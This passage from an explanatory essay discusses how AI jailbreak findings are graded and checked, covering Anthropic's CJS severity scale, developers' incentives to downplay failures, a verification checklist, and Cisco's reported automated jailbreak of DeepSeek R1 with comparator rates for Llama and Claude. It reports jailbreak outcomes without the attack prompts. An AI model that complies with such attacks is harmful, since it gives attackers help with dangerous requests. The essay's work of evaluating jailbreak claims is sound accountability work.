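Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks, so counting a model's jailbreaks or averaging their levels would be close to meaningless. The scale also grades a single jailbreak rather than the model, so it doesn't account for how many other jailbreaks exist or for harms outside hacking.

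Other organizations also have scales. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's as explicitly modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate software flaws. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a severity score from 0 to 10 for a bounty program, with pass marks researchers can check their results against before submitting. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November 2026.

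### Should developers grade their own failures?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object that developers now usually grade jailbreaks in private, by rules that outsiders can't see. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Fear of lawsuits may be another reason, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone suing it.

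A published scale removes some of this freedom, but less than it seems to. The rule against lowering a level applies only after someone has scored the axes, and a developer that wants a low grade needs to win the argument on only one axis. If it can show that other models give the same help, capability gain is 0 and the other axes don't affect the grade. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably be graded this way, because Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the one exploit in the report. That grade wouldn't address what else the technique might unlock, which was the officials' main worry.

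Anthropic's scale rightly grades a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have, and outsiders can rerun a comparison with public models. Developers are also in the best position to reproduce a jailbreak quickly, and security companies that sell protection have an incentive to grade everything as critical. For these reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic wrote the scale to excuse itself. But the company with the most to lose shouldn't make the final judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the major developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, so a reader can't assume that someone else is checking.

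Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, with appeals going to an independent assessor. A company's leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the assessor, and the company would publish how often that happened. This seems about right, and a simple test could show how much outside grading is needed. Several developers could each grade the same 20 old jailbreaks, some of their own models and some of their rivals', without seeing one another's scores. If each company graded its own models' failures a level lower than the others did, there would be a strong case for outside graders.

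### How to check a finding

Journalists, buyers and officials can all start with the same steps. The first five take about an hour.

1. Find the original report. If there is only a screenshot or a quotation, treat the finding as a rumor.
2. Restate the claim in one plain sentence, with the model's exact name and no adjectives. "DeepSeek is unsafe" becomes "an automated attack got R1 to comply with 50 of 50 requests".
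3. Look for the denominator, which is what the percentage is a percentage of. It could be prompts, attempts, conversations or whole investigations. If the unit is prompts, look for the number of attempts at each.
4. Read the score of every comparator, including those in charts, and write down the closest one as well as the most distant.
5. Look up what the tester sells, and whether anyone else has tested the model. Gray Swan's tracker alone has reports on 78 models.
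6. Ask the tester for whatever is missing, and ask the developer to respond. Allow a day or two.
7. Ask someone independent to rerun the test, or to test the same claim another way. This usually takes weeks.
8. Until then, wait or call the result provisional.

A reporter who spent an hour on Cisco's post could have found the random sample of 50 prompts, Llama's 96% result and Cisco's new security product, all public that day. The post didn't include the number of attempts, so the reporter would have had to ask Cisco for it, and could have told readers if Cisco didn't answer.

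Questions to a developer work best when they are specific enough that the answer could turn out to be false. "Is your model safe?" will get a statement about how seriously the company takes safety. It is better to ask which version the testers used, whether the company has reproduced the result, whether an ordinary customer would have had the same filters, and which of the model's replies the company considers harmless. If the company says that other models do the same, the next step is to ask which ones and test them. Its answer should also be checked against the original claim, because a company can truthfully say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak when the report was about a narrow one. A company's silence doesn't confirm the finding, since some developers don't answer researchers either.

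The rerun is slow because of the human work involved. A test with 200 prompts on each of six models would produce at least 1,200 replies. Reading them at a minute each would take one person at least 20 hours, and having a second reader check the first would double that. The team also has to get access to the models, agree on what counts as harmful and give the developer time to respond. A team that has the original attack and prompts could rerun the test on a single model in a few days, but would repeat any fault in the original design.

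How to treat the finding in the meantime depends on the reader's job. A journalist can publish straight away if the story says that one company ran the test and nobody has repeated it. The journalist should also set a date for going back to the story, since provisional reports otherwise tend not to be updated.

A buyer can run its own test without settling the public argument. A bank, for example, can write 50 harmful requests that matter to it and 50 harmless ones that resemble them, then have someone attack the chatbot in the same setup its customers will use. Two people could do this in two or three days. If all 50 attacks fail, the true success rate for requests and attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 6%, but that result is more useful to the bank than someone else's percentage for a model with different filters.

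Officials can see the parts of a study that are kept secret from others. They can ask a government institute to examine the attack and the model's replies, then publish its conclusions with the supporting numbers. If officials have to act before the institute finishes, they can set a date to review its findings.

### Cisco's finding, rewritten

The rewritten version has to fit in a news story, so it can't carry all eleven items. It should keep the count, the nearest rival, a distant one, the tester's interest and the most important gap. Claude is a better choice than o1-preview for the distant rival, because Cisco's follow-up paper more than doubled o1-preview's score and left Claude's alone. In January 2025 an accurate story could have begun like this:

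Researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, used an automated attack to get DeepSeek's R1 model to comply with all 50 harmful requests picked at random from a public collection. The same attack succeeded on 48 of the requests with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 18 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cisco hasn't said how many attempts each request took, and nobody outside the team has repeated the test yet.
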